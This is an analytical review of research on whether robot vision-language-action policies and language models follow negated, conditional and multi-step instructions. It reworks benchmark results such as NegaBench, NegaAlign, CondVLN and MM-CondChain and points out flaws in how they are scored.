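A person giving a robot a negated command can name the right object along with the wrong one ("give me the spoon, not the knife"), or leave the robot to work out what is allowed ("give me a tool, except the knife"). A robot that ignores everything after the comma will still obey the first command. The second is harder because the only specific tool the person names is the one to avoid.

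### Negated mentions of irrelevant objects

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, tested the easier kind of negated command in simulation. In their benchmark, INT-ACT, they added a phrase with "not" or "don't" about an irrelevant object to four plain commands, such as putting a carrot on a plate. They measured both success and intention, counting intention as correct if the gripper came within 5 cm of the right object at any moment.

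| Policy | Intention, plain | Intention, negated | Success, plain | Success, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 100% | 71.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Magma | 96.6% | 79.2% | 27.7% | 14.2% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 95.9% | 71.9% | 46.5% | 22.2% |
| π0, fine-tuned with reworded commands | 96.9% | 78.1% | 55.2% | 33.0% |
| π0, trained on one robot dataset only | 91.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 39.2% |

(Two versions of Octo, an older policy that is not built on a VLM, succeeded in under 5% of trials even with the plain commands.)

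Fang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that VLAs lose some of the language ability of the VLMs they are built on. But most of the fall in intention comes from a single task, putting orange juice on a plate. With the negated phrase, the fine-tuned π0 approached the juice in only 3% of trials and moved a wrong object in 78%. In another part of the benchmark, the researchers put an orange next to the juice and gave the plain command. π0 then approached the juice in 1% of trials and again moved the wrong object in 78%. All five policies in the table did slightly worse with the orange and the plain command than with the negated phrase. The orange, or the word "orange" in "orange juice", therefore probably caused the failures, rather than the negation.

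On the other three tasks, intention fell by 7 points or less. Success often fell much further (from 52% to 29% for the fine-tuned π0), so the arm usually went to the right object but then failed to complete the task. These tasks therefore provide little evidence about whether the policies understand exclusions.

### How NegaBench tests exclusions

Li and colleagues' benchmark, NegaBench, mostly uses the harder kind of command. It has ten simulated scenarios for a two-armed robot, two for each of five kinds of exclusion. Each scenario has both affirmative and negated commands for the same scene and skills, and the benchmark has 25 affirmative and 13 negated commands in total. The researchers ran 100 trials per command and used only starting layouts in which a scripted program could complete the task.

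The table shows π0.5 after training on affirmative demonstrations only. The guessing column gives its estimated success rate on the negated commands if it picked an option at random. This estimate is the policy's affirmative success rate multiplied by the share of options the command permits. That share is half in most scenarios and two thirds with three foods. For commands with two exclusions, it is a quarter, assuming the scene offers all four combinations.

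| Exclusion | Example | Affirmative | Guessing | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "place any food except the chips on the plate" | 91.6% | 54% | 3.5% |
| Attribute | "pick the cup that is not full" | 88.0% | 44% | 0.5% |
| Comparison | "pick the cup but not the nearest one" | 89.0% | 45% | 7.0% |
| Goal location | "pick up the bread but don't place it on the table" | 96.0% | 48% | 0% |
| Several at once | "pick up a dumbbell, not the red one and not the biggest one" | 99.3% | 25% | 2.0% |
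| Average | | 92.8% | 43% | 2.6% |

π0.5 scored far below chance in every category of negated command. It clearly has the skills and responds to the commands, but it does what they exclude. GR00T behaved the same way, with 71.1% success on affirmative commands and 1.05% on negated ones.

π0 scored higher on negated commands (15.4%), but not because it understood them better. Nearly all of its successes came from the object, attribute and comparison scenarios, and its affirmative success was only 68.2%. In one of the attribute scenarios, it succeeded in 52% of trials with affirmative commands and 52% with the negated one, as it would by picking one of two objects at random. In the other, it scored 65% and 36%. A policy that goes for the named object about two times in three would score almost exactly that, because the negated command names the wrong one. π0 did better on these commands than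 π0.5 by following words less reliably.

Li and colleagues also tested *APT* (2026), a VLA designed to keep more of the VLM's knowledge. Its action expert learns in one stage with every language token masked, so it works from images alone. Learned gates control how much of the VLM's output enters each of the expert's layers. APT succeeded on 75.5% of affirmative commands but 8.2% of negated ones, so preserving what the VLM knows about language was not enough to produce the right movements.

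### From the words to the movement

To find out where the excluded object gets its influence, Li and colleagues compared the movements that a policy predicts for a permitted command and for the excluded one, with the same camera images. They then blocked some of the attention links and measured how much of the difference remained:

difference with links blocked / difference with all links intact

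A ratio of 1 means the choice of command affects the movement as much as before, and 0 means it has no effect. The ratio stayed near 1 in the deeper layers when the action tokens had no direct access to the words, but fell to nearly 0 when the image tokens had no access to them. The command therefore affects the movement mainly by changing how the network represents the image. For "pick up the red drink", the image tokens might mark the red drink as the target, and the action expert would then make the robot reach for whatever they mark.

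This agrees with the relocation study by Zhang and colleagues, in which the direct route from words to action had little effect in familiar scenes but misdirected the arm once objects had moved. The masking result may therefore not hold in unfamiliar layouts. It may also depend on the model's design. In GR00T N1.7, according to Wulff and Cangelosi, the action module reads the language tokens only in every fourth layer by default.

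### How NegaAlign works

Li and colleagues' method, NegaAlign, starts with a policy that already follows affirmative commands. For the simulated tasks, the researchers wrote 13 sets of commands by hand, each with a negated command, one or more permitted commands and an excluded command. In one set, the negated command is "pick up the drink that is not red", the permitted command is to pick up the green drink and the excluded command is to pick up the red one.

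At each training step, the system draws one of these sets, along with a moment from an existing demonstration of a permitted command. It runs the same images from that moment through two networks with different commands. The original network, frozen as the teacher, receives the permitted command and the excluded one. The student, a copy with extra layers, receives the permitted command and the negated one.

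The extra layers sit in front of eight of the backbone's layers in π0 and π0.5. Each one compresses the words of the command into a content code c, with 224 numbers, and a polarity code p, with 32. A small network turns c into r, an estimate of what the content code would be for the permitted command. The polarity code sets a gate g between 0 and 1. The vector hₜ for each word then becomes

hₜ + g·Δₜ

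where Δₜ depends on the difference r − c and on the word itself. Training moves r towards the content code of the permitted command. It also pushes g towards 1 for negated commands and towards 0 for affirmative ones, so that "pick up the drink that is red" passes through almost unchanged.

A change to the words must also reach the image tokens. The two teacher runs differ only in the command, so the image tokens that differ most between them show which parts of the picture matter for the choice. In the middle layers, these tokens mostly cover the relevant objects. For those tokens, training pulls the student's representation under the negated command towards the teacher's representation under the command that asks for the permitted object. After training, the action expert should receive roughly the same input as if the person had asked for the green drink.

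Training updates only the extra layers, which have 11.6 million parameters out of 3.7 billion in π0.5. It uses no demonstrations of negated commands and never runs the action expert.

### Compared with demonstrations and rewriting

Li and colleagues trained each policy on affirmative demonstrations plus 800 demonstrations of the negated commands. They also paired a version of π0.5 trained only on affirmative demonstrations with a separate generative VLM, Qwen3-VL-2B, which rewrote every command based on the scene before the policy received it.

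| Policy and method | Affirmative | Negated | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, negated demonstrations | 91.4% | 88.60% | 179.9 hours |
| π0.5, NegaAlign | 92.5% | 88.45% | 4.6 hours |
| π0.5, rewritten commands | 71.6% | 55.7% | none added |
| π0, negated demonstrations | 71.7% | 71.3% | 251.4 hours |
| π0, NegaAlign | 68.4% | 63.3% | 3.3 hours |
| GR00T, negated demonstrations | 75.5% | 68.9% | 87.6 hours |
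| GR00T, NegaAlign | 72.9% | 57.8% | 2.7 hours |

For π0.5, NegaAlign did almost exactly as well as training on demonstrations. The difference in training time overstates how much NegaAlign saves, because the longer runs apparently include learning the tasks, while NegaAlign starts after the tasks have been learned. Its bigger advantage may be that it doesn't require collecting 800 demonstrations.

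NegaAlign did less well with the other two policies, for different reasons. On object exclusions, π0 succeeded in 24.8% of negated trials but only 29.4% of affirmative ones, so most of its failures on negated commands came from poor manipulation. GR00T also succeeded in 24.8% of negated trials but in 59.8% of affirmative ones, so it had the skill for many of the trials it failed and still had a language problem. With several exclusions at once, GR00T scored 47.0% after NegaAlign and 92.3% after training on demonstrations.

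Li and colleagues conclude from the rewriting result that rewriting is not an effective solution in this setting. The result by category is more favourable:

| Exclusion | Rewritten commands | NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 52.0% | 77.5% |
| Attribute | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Comparison | 25.5% | 78.0% |
| Goal location | 60.5% | 93.5% |
| Several at once | 46.5% | 98.8% |

Rewriting worked as well as NegaAlign for attributes, where one simple description can replace the negation. With other commands, the VLM made several kinds of mistake. It left unchanged the command about the dumbbell that is neither red nor the biggest. It turned a command to pick a shoe other than the biggest into one for "the white shoe", a description that may not fit the right shoe and was probably not in the policy's training data. When a person excluded both the black dumbbell and the smallest one, its rewrite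 specified a red dumbbell but left out the size.

A better rewriter would avoid many of these errors. Qwen3-VL-2B is small and, with a plain prompt, scored no better than chance on NegVQA's negated questions. If a stronger VLM always produced one of the permitted commands from the training data, π0.5 should succeed about as often as it does with affirmative commands, or roughly 93% of the time, which would beat NegaAlign. A simple way to prevent the fall in affirmative success from 92.8% to 71.6% is to rewrite only commands that contain a negation. Slowness is a more lasting drawback, since this system called the VLM every time the policy planned its next movements.

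### Removing parts of the method

The researchers removed or moved parts of NegaAlign to find out which ones matter for π0.5.

| Version | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| No alignment of image tokens | 91.3% | 21.4% |
| Ungated layers in place of the gated ones | 40.5% | 86.7% |
| Layers placed earlier in the backbone | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| Layers placed later in the backbone | 91.9% | 62.2% |

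The large loss without alignment supports the masking result. The layers still learned to revise the words, but this had little effect on the movement unless training also acted on the image tokens.

Without the gate, the layers also change affirmative commands. The resulting 40.5% is about what π0.5 would score by picking at random in every scene. This version would look excellent on a test with only negated commands.

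Placing the layers later probably works less well because the command's effect on the image tokens is less focused there. In the deeper layers, the differences between permitted and excluded commands spread from the relevant objects into the background.

### Results on a physical arm

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with π0.5 on a real robot arm. They trained the model on 500 demonstrations, 50 for each of ten affirmative commands, and then applied NegaAlign with five sets of commands. They ran 50 trials of each negated command.

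| Negated command | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a piece of tableware, but not the knife | 17 | 37 |
| Put meat and vegetables on plates without mixing them | 9 | 40 |
| Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks | 4 | 47 |
| Put everything in the cabinet except the diamond | 1 | 50 |
| Put a bowl in the microwave, except the steel one | 0 | 48 |
| Total out of 250 | 31 (12.4%) | 222 (88.8%) |

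Success on affirmative commands barely changed (229 of 250 trials before and 227 after). When told to, the arm still handed over the knife in 21 of 25 trials and put the steel bowl in the microwave in 23 of 25, so it had not simply learned to avoid these objects. The extra layers raised the time per prediction only from 482 to 494 milliseconds.

The knife command remained the least reliable, failing in 13 of 50 trials. "Hand me the spoon" failed in 2 of 25, and at that rate ordinary handling errors would account for about four of the 13 failures. With so few trials, chance could explain some of the rest. The researchers do not report how many of the failures ended with the robot handing over the knife.

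### Negation in general or a fixed set of commands?

These scores show that the policies learned to follow particular negated commands, but not that they learned negation in general. The paper's appendices list the 13 negated commands used to train NegaAlign in simulation, and they match the 13 in the benchmark. The five commands for the physical arm also appear in its training. The researchers report no tests with new wordings or new exclusions. They define the problem narrowly, as adapting a policy to "a given set of target negated instructions", but elsewhere they describe the method as enabling a VLA to understand negation.

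A policy could pass by learning that "the drink that is not red" means the green drink. The training encourages this, because every image for that command comes from a demonstration of picking up the green drink. If the table held only a red drink and a yellow one, such a policy would have no green drink to pick up, even though the yellow drink would be the correct choice.

Some results rule out the simplest shortcuts. In the dumbbell scenario, one command excludes red and the biggest, and another excludes black and the smallest. π0.5 scored 99.0% on this scenario after NegaAlign, so it wasn't choosing the same dumbbell every time. It could still have learned each command separately.

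Researchers could run a stricter test in the existing scenes. They could train on "the drink that is not red" and then ask for "the drink that is not green", or train on "except the chips" and "except the fries" and then test "except the hamburger". They could also change the wording to "anything but the chips". The policy already has the skills to carry out these commands, so failures would suggest that it had trouble with the language. The policies trained on negated demonstrations need the same test, because their demonstrations cover the same 13 commands.

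### Prohibitions as safety constraints

A success rate counts a robot that drops the spoon and one that hands over the knife as the same failure, though only the second is dangerous. (For the wider risk that VLAs act unsafely, Li and colleagues cite two 2026 safety benchmarks, HazardArena and ForesightSafety-VLA.)

*Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) measured violations separately. Its simulated benchmark, NegGrasp, tests where a multi-fingered robot hand grips an object. The commands forbid touching a part that people might naturally hold, as in "grasp the mug, but never touch the handle", and use twelve expressions for avoidance. A grasp counts as a violation if any part of the hand comes within 4 mm of the forbidden part.

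When a command forbade touching a part of an object, such as its handle, two existing grasping models, DexGYS and DextER, touched it in 55.3% and 57.9% of cases. The researchers suspect affirmation bias, in which the models take any mention of a part as an instruction to touch it, since every part named in the training data was a part to touch. Their main results don't establish this, because they include no comparison with the same commands without the prohibition. The models might be ignoring the prohibition and touching the part as often as they would have without it.

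The proposed system separates the prohibition from the rest of the command. A language model extracts the positive part ("grasp the mug") and the forbidden part ("handle"), and another model marks the handle on a 3D scan of the object. A generator then develops 16 candidate grasps at once, starting from noise and refining them in 25 steps. At each step, the system estimates where the fingers will end up. If they are heading for the handle, it compares two predicted directions of change, v for "grasp the mug" and u for "grasp the mug by the handle", and replaces v with

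v + 4q

where q is the part of v − u at right angles to v. This pushes the contact points away from the handle without cancelling the movement towards the mug. Twice during the process, the system also drops candidates that seem likely to touch the handle and copies better ones. At the end, it checks the geometry of the remaining grasps and chooses one.

| System | Violations | Right part held, forbidden part avoided | Stable grasp, no violation |
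|---|---|---|---|
| DexGYS, original command | 55.3% | 43.6% | 27.6% |
| DexGYS, parsing and selection | 36.2% | 56.0% | 36.0% |
| DextER, original command | 57.9% | 34.1% | 22.4% |
| DextER, parsing and selection | 29.9% | 51.5% | 31.0% |
| New generator, parsing and selection | 19.6% | 58.6% | 38.3% |
| New generator, with steering | 17.2% | 61.5% | 38.7% |

DextER had a violation rate of 58%. Parsing the command and choosing among 16 candidates lowered it by 28 percentage points, the new generator by about 10 more, and the steering the paper is named after by only 2.4. As with the parser-based corrections for CLIP, the model that produces the output never has to interpret the negation.

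The table gives equal weight to 27 combinations of object type and forbidden part. If every trial counts equally instead, the steered system violated the prohibition in 6.9% of cases, but mug handles made up 64% of the trials, so the table's higher rate is a better guide to how the system would do with varied objects. Either rate would be too high for a blade or a hot surface, and a robot would need a further safeguard, such as refusing to move when no candidate grasp keeps a safe distance. Kim and colleagues' system instead relaxes the required distance and returns the grasp that violates the constraint least.

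People also prohibit actions while the robot is already moving. In tests of Hi Robot, the system in which a VLM planner directs a VLA, a user said "that's not trash" as the robot was clearing a table, and the robot put the bowl back down. This was not a command, so the planner had to work out which action the user objected to and how to reverse it. Shi and colleagues found that Hi Robot's instruction accuracy was on average over 40% higher than with GPT-4o as the planner, and that it also beat the same kind of VLA with no planner. The average includes complex requests and many kinds of interruption, so it does not measure how often the robot obeyed a prohibition. Spoken corrections also depend on the user noticing the mistake while the robot can still undo it.

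## Conditional instructions

The command "If the drawer is open, take out the blue cube, otherwise knock on it three times" has two branches, and which one applies depends on whether the drawer is open. To obey the command, a robot has to get six things right.

| Step | For this command | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Find the scope | Work out which actions depend on the drawer | Treating the knocking as a separate command |
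| Gather evidence | Look at the drawer | Deciding from a view that hides it |
| Judge the condition | Decide whether it is open | Taking a slightly open drawer for a closed one |
| Choose the branch | Match "open" to the cube and "closed" to the knocking | Taking the first branch every time |
| Carry it out | Grasp the cube and lift it out | Dropping the cube |
| Leave the other branch alone | Don't knock as well | Doing a bit of both |

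The example comes from *WoW* (2025), which presents a model that generates videos of robots at work. When the model received the original command, the robot in the video often tried to open the drawer, knock and grasp all at once. To avoid this, the researchers had a VLM look at the first frame and replace the command with a plain one.

The scope of a condition can be ambiguous even for people. In "If the door is shut, go round and bring me the parcel", the speaker presumably wants the parcel either way, but the grammar also allows a reading in which the listener should bring it only if the door is shut. The listener has to choose between these readings based on what people usually want.

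Errors at the six steps multiply. Suppose a robot gets the scope right 98% of the time, finds the relevant evidence 90% of the time, judges the condition correctly 95% of the time, picks the matching branch 95% of the time, completes it 85% of the time and leaves the other branch alone 98% of the time. If these errors are independent, its success rate is

0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.98 ≈ 0.66

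A second condition nested inside the first repeats the first four steps and lowers the rate to 53%.

Real errors probably overlap, which makes the product too pessimistic. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested the independence assumption on 14 language models, using several constraints per task instead of several steps. If a model satisfies a single constraint with probability q and failures are independent, it should satisfy k constraints with probability qᵏ. Every model beat that by about 3 points for two constraints and 6 for three, apparently because failures cluster in the same hard tasks.

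A robot can also succeed by guessing the right branch. If it chooses the right branch with probability b and completes that branch with probability e, its success rate is b × e. When it guesses between two branches, b is 0.5, so telling it the right branch can only double its success rate. If e is 0.2, the rate rises from 10% to 20%, and any further improvement has to come from better movement.

### Conditions to watch for

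A robot can check once whether a drawer is open and then act. With "If it spills, stop," the robot has to keep checking while it pours, because the condition is false at the start and may become true at any moment.

Frequent checks make false alarms a problem. If a robot checks once a second and wrongly sees a spill in one check out of 1,000, the chance that it stops for no reason during a ten-minute task is

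1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

Successive camera images look alike, so the errors would cluster and the real figure would be lower. Requiring several positive checks in a row reduces false alarms but delays the robot's reaction to a real spill.

"Until" also requires repeated checks. To "stir until the sugar has dissolved", a robot has to keep stirring while the condition is false and stop when it becomes true. "Unless" contains a hidden negation, since "put the cup away unless it is dirty" means "if the cup is not dirty, put it away". A model that read "unless" as "if" would put away the dirty cups and leave out the clean ones.

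Some robot systems use a separate component to monitor conditions. *ConditionNET* (2025) trains a vision-language model to recognise what should be true before and after an action. Before pouring juice, for example, the cup should be there, and afterwards the juice should be in it, with none spilled. The model is fast enough to check these conditions with every new observation. In a demonstration in *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026), a robot received the instruction "When a green bowl appears, put the spoon in it." The system treated the bowl's appearance as a condition to monitor, waited while a purple and then an orange bowl appeared, and acted when the green one did. This was a single successful case, so it doesn't show how often the system misses the bowl or acts too early.

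### How CondVLN tests navigation

Lee and colleagues' CondVLN benchmark contains over 11,500 conditional instructions for agents navigating simulated buildings. A program writes the instructions from scene graphs, which list the rooms, the objects in them and the spatial relations between objects. To make a condition true, the program picks an object that is in the room, and to make it false, one that is elsewhere in the building. If a room has two lamps, it adds a description such as "near the bed". Each instruction therefore has a known correct branch.

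The instructions become more complex in two ways. Nesting puts one condition inside another ("if A, then if B go to x, otherwise go to y; otherwise go to z"). Chaining adds alternatives ("if A go to x, otherwise if B go to y, otherwise go to z"). Nesting depth and chain length both go up to three.

Every condition is about whether a room contains an object. An agent can confirm that a coffee table is there by seeing it once, but has to search the whole room to confirm that it isn't, so false conditions should be harder to judge. Lee and colleagues don't break down their results by whether the condition was true, so they can't show whether agents simply favour the first branch.

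They score each run in two ways. Let m be the number of waypoints on the correct branch and k the number that the agent reached in order before missing one. Then

branch selection accuracy = k / m

conditional success = 1 if k = m and the agent also stops at the final goal, otherwise 0

The benchmark averages both scores over runs. The first measures progress along the correct branch, although it is called an accuracy of selection. An agent that chooses correctly but then gets stuck behind a sofa scores zero, as does one that chooses wrongly. Neither formula penalises an agent for visiting the other branch's destination on the way.

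Another rule makes the averages hard to compare. On routes without waypoints, a successful run counts as 1 in both averages, but a failed run is left out. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5 of 50 runs with waypoints and 10 of 50 runs without. Its ordinary success rate is 15%, but its conditional success rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Different agents can also be scored on different sets of runs as a result.

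Lee and colleagues tested four navigation agents without retraining them. NaVid and NaVILA are VLMs that other researchers had trained to navigate. Open-Nav has a language model reason about what the agent sees, and VLN-Zero reasons over a scene graph. Each cell in the table below gives an agent's ordinary success rate, then its conditional success rate, on one of four collections of buildings.

| Agent | ReplicaCAD | AI2-THOR | Gibson | Matterport3D |
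|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | 16.3% / 9.2% | 18.4% / 11.2% | 1.0% / 0% | 5.1% / 0% |
| NaVILA | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 2.0% / 0% |
| Open-Nav | 29.0% / 33.3% | 54.0% / 29.9% | 12.0% / 1.1% | 18.0% / 7.1% |
| VLN-Zero | 28.0% / 14.0% | 47.0% / 21.0% | 8.0% / 2.1% | 19.0% / 9.9% |
| VLN-Zero with oracle | 22.0% / 12.0% | 46.0% / 29.0% | 7.0% / 2.1% | 16.0% / 5.8% |

Open-Nav's conditional success rate on ReplicaCAD is higher than its ordinary success rate. Conditional success requires ordinary success, so this would be impossible if both rates covered the same runs. The exclusion rule therefore affects the results.

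Agents usually score lower on the conditional measure than on ordinary success. The goal of each run is the end of the correct branch, so an agent that succeeds in the ordinary sense has ended up in the right place. The lower conditional score therefore means that agents missed waypoints, or that the two averages cover different runs. Lee and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that agents reach plausible goals without following the right branch.

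### What happens when the agent knows the branch

In the last row of the table, VLN-Zero no longer has to choose a branch, because the benchmark's oracle gives it a plain instruction for the correct one, with any waypoints listed in order.

The oracle didn't produce the sharp rise in success that would suggest branching is the main difficulty. VLN-Zero's ordinary success rate was slightly lower with the oracle in all four collections. Its conditional success rate rose on AI2-THOR, stayed the same on Gibson and fell on the other two. VLN-Zero's rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 runs per collection. The standard error for a rate of 20% would then be about 4 points, so the small falls could be due to chance. A large benefit from the oracle would still have been visible.

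The oracle looks better when the results are split by type of instruction. These are the conditional success rates:

| Instruction | Open-Nav | VLN-Zero | VLN-Zero with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 17.2% | 9.0% | 13.3% |
| Nested, depth 2 | 14.1% | 11.8% | 14.0% |
| Nested, depth 3 | 12.3% | 10.1% | 17.6% |
| Chain of 2 | 11.5% | 18.5% | 24.6% |
| Chain of 3 | 11.3% | 9.9% | 6.5% |

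The paper's abstract reports that the oracle improves performance twofold. This is true for chains of two when compared with Open-Nav (24.6% against 11.5%). The text also claims a twofold lead at nesting depth 3, but the figures give a ratio of 1.4, and Open-Nav does better on single conditions. Because Open-Nav is a different agent, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the oracle. Compared with VLN-Zero, the agent it is built on, the oracle improves performance by at most a factor of 1.75 and does worse on chains of three, although the paper describes it as consistently better.

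On instructions with one condition, the oracle, which supplies the correct branch, raised VLN-Zero's success rate from 9.0% to 13.3%. If the agent was equally good at completing its chosen branch with and without the oracle, it chose the right branch on its own about two thirds of the time (9.0 / 13.3). Even with the oracle, 87% of the scored runs failed, so most of the remaining difficulty lies in finding the named object and getting to it.

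The oracle's instructions have the conditions removed, so nesting and chaining cannot directly cause its success rate to vary from 6.5% to 24.6% across the rows. The routes, the number of waypoints, the excluded runs and chance are more likely causes. They could also affect the other columns, so the table is weak evidence that more complex logic makes navigation harder.

An earlier benchmark, *NavSpace* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2025), has 1,228 instructions in six categories, including one for "if... otherwise..." instructions. One such instruction tells the agent to wait by a cabinet and stop if it sees the keys, and otherwise to go and check the front door. To train their own agent on these commands, the researchers rewrote existing route instructions. One template adds a true condition at the end of the route ("if you see the lamp, stop, otherwise go to..."). Another begins with an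 object that isn't there ("if you see a piano, stay where you are, otherwise follow the route"). In both, the correct behaviour is to follow the original route, so an agent could learn these examples without checking either condition.

### Conditions in text agents

Text-only agents don't have to see or move, so they offer a useful comparison. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, collected 707 instructions for 50 real applications of language models. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Some constraints always apply, while others depend on a condition, such as having to include a certain keyword if the output exceeds 100 words. The researchers estimate that about 43% of constraints in such applications are conditional. (In robot datasets, as Wanna and colleagues found, conditionals are rare.)

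The 15 models satisfied between 46% and 60% of the plain constraints but only 24% to 42% of the conditional ones. GPT-4o, for example, scored 58.0% and 35.1%. The conditional constraints might also have been harder for other reasons, so Qi and colleagues took the ones that four of the models had failed, removed the "if" part and ran the models again. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, presumably those in which the model had not recognised that the condition was met. In the rest, the model still failed to satisfy the constraint when it applied unconditionally.

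This roughly accounts for the gap between GPT-4o's scores on conditional and plain constraints. GPT-4o failed 64.9% of the conditional constraints, and correcting 30% of those failures would raise its score from 35% to about 55%, close to its score on plain ones.

The benchmark scores a conditional constraint only when its condition is met, so a model that obeyed every such constraint regardless of the condition would get full marks. The low scores show that models overlook conditions that hold, but the test cannot detect whether they also follow constraints whose conditions are not met.

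Small language models can handle a short, clear conditional. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) tested three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on rules in six languages, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The models were 93% to 100% accurate. Each prompt included eight solved examples, so the models may have relied partly on those.

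The researchers also looked for the separate steps inside the models by copying the vector at the last position from one run into another. In the middle layers, copying from a run with a false condition into one with a true condition almost always switched the answer. The answer almost never switched when the condition was true in both runs but the first run's rule had "dog" and "cat" swapped. At that point, the vector therefore encodes whether the condition is true, but not yet the answer. They found no equally general mechanism for choosing the branch. A direction in the vector space that switched between "dog" and "cat" had no effect on "fox" and "owl".

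In *Collaborating with language models for embodied reasoning*, Dasgupta, Kaeser-Chen and colleagues (2023) separately measured how often a language model chose the right branch of a conditional command in a simple grid world. The command had the form "if this object is good, pick up X, otherwise pick up Y", and the agent had to go and examine the object to find out whether it was good. The language model planned, a second component moved the agent, and a third reported what the examination had revealed. Given the report, a planner with 7 billion parameters named the right object 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and one with 70 billion did so 96% of the time. Today's small models are probably much better at this step, as the results of Thavarasa and Sukumar suggest.

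### Conditions about images

*MM-CondChain* (2026) tests generative VLMs on chains of conditions about photographs, charts and sequences of app screenshots. It has 975 pairs of instructions. In one version of each pair, every condition is true, and the model should follow the chain to the end and answer the final question. In the other, a small change makes one condition false, and the model should leave the chain there and answer a different question. If T is the accuracy on the first version and F the accuracy on the second, the combined score is

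2TF / (T + F)

which is low if either accuracy is low. The table shows results for the photographs.

| Model | All conditions true | One condition false | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 12.8% | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7% | 13.1% | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 95.5% | 20.9% | 34.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 55.3% | 45.7 |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 33.7% | 47.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 45.0% | 55.9 |

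Gemini 3 Pro also had the best average over all three kinds of image, at 53.3. The results cover models released up to early 2026.

Most of the models tend to act as if the conditions hold. GPT-4o averages 48% over the two versions but nearly always fails when it should stop. A model with this tendency would click "Allow" on a permission request even when the user's conditions for accepting it weren't met. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, did better when a condition was false.

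The models may miss the detail that makes a condition false, or they may detect it but not act on it. Many of the conditions combine several properties with "and" and "or", so a model can easily miss one. With simpler conditions in chains of the same depth, the combined score of Gemini 3 Flash rose from 47.2 to 65.3 and that of GPT-4o from 22.2 to 34.8. Judging the conditions is therefore a large part of the problem. Asking about each condition separately would show how much of the problem remains when a model judges them all correctly.

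Longer chains also lowered the scores. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.7 with up to two conditions, 53.9 with up to four and 47.2 with up to six. If the score behaved like a product of independent steps, tripling the number of conditions would cube it, from 0.707 to 0.35. The actual fall was smaller, as in *ComplexIF*. (This is only a rough comparison, because a model should leave the chain early when a condition is false.)

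The labels can be wrong because a program checks each condition against a list of facts that Gemini 3 Pro extracted from the image. If the list wrongly describes a car as red, the program will confirm the wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro generated the whole benchmark and also scored highest on it, so some of its lead could come from repeating its own mistakes.

### Conditionals in robot manipulation

There is very little evidence on whether manipulation policies can follow conditionals. Several benchmarks from 2026 test related abilities, but not this one. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) has four tasks labelled "conditional logic", but their instructions specify things like the smallest object or "a red or a blue object", and none contains an "if". *RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares "branches", but these are separate commands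 for the same scene, such as pressing switches in different orders. *One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) covers prohibitions, exclusions, numbers and order, but not conditions, and it tests language models that choose from a list of actions.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test of conditional instructions in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They gave six robot policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving in every run, and five of them completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs. Adding the warning "if no task is given do not move" at the start stopped none of the six.

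This doesn't prove that the policies misunderstood "if". The test used only one wording and didn't include the plain command "do not move", which the policies might have ignored too. The condition is also unusual because it is about the instruction, not the scene. A simpler explanation is that the training demonstrations always show the robot doing a task, so the policies have never learned to keep still.

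That would affect ordinary conditionals too. "If there is a jar, close it" doesn't say what to do when there is no jar on the table, but the right response is to do nothing. A policy might judge the condition correctly and still be unable to keep the arm still. Jang and colleagues tried to teach one of the policies to do this by fine-tuning it on examples that pair an empty or meaningless instruction with a motionless arm. The policy no longer completed tasks that nobody had requested, but the arm reliably stayed in place in only one of three training runs.

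Many policies would also fail a test of conditionals because they don't follow plain commands well enough. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ManipScope*, started robots from the same position several times and named a different target object each time. Ten policies chose correctly for every target in only 3.9% of 1,000 starting positions, compared with 16% for choosing at random. If such a policy took the wrong branch of a conditional, the "if" would probably not be the cause. An agent based on GPT-6, which controls the robot through software tools, chose correctly for every target in 88% of cases, so testing conditionals on an agent like that could be meaningful.

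## Multi-step instructions

One task in the simulated benchmark LIBERO is to "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it". To do this, a robot needs more than the ability to place bowls and close drawers. The robot also has to work out that "it" means the drawer, not the bowl, place the bowl first, and notice when the bowl is in before starting to close the drawer.

Longer tasks also require the robot to remember what it has already done, especially when the scene doesn't show it. In one task from *AGM* (2026), the robot places a cube on a target a given number of times and then presses a button. A person puts the cube back after each placement, so the scene looks much the same before the second placement as before the fifth. Remembering several events is harder than remembering one. The best model in *Memory Without Curation* (2026) succeeded in 81.0% of trials on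 tasks that depend on one past event and 62.5% on tasks that depend on a sequence of events.

### What success rate to expect

A low score on a long task is not in itself a sign that the robot has misunderstood the command. If pᵢ is the success rate of step i on its own and the steps are independent, the whole sequence succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A robot that completes each step 95% of the time will complete a five-step task 77% of the time and a ten-step task 60% of the time. It could therefore fail 40% of ten-step tasks even if it has no particular difficulty following sequences.

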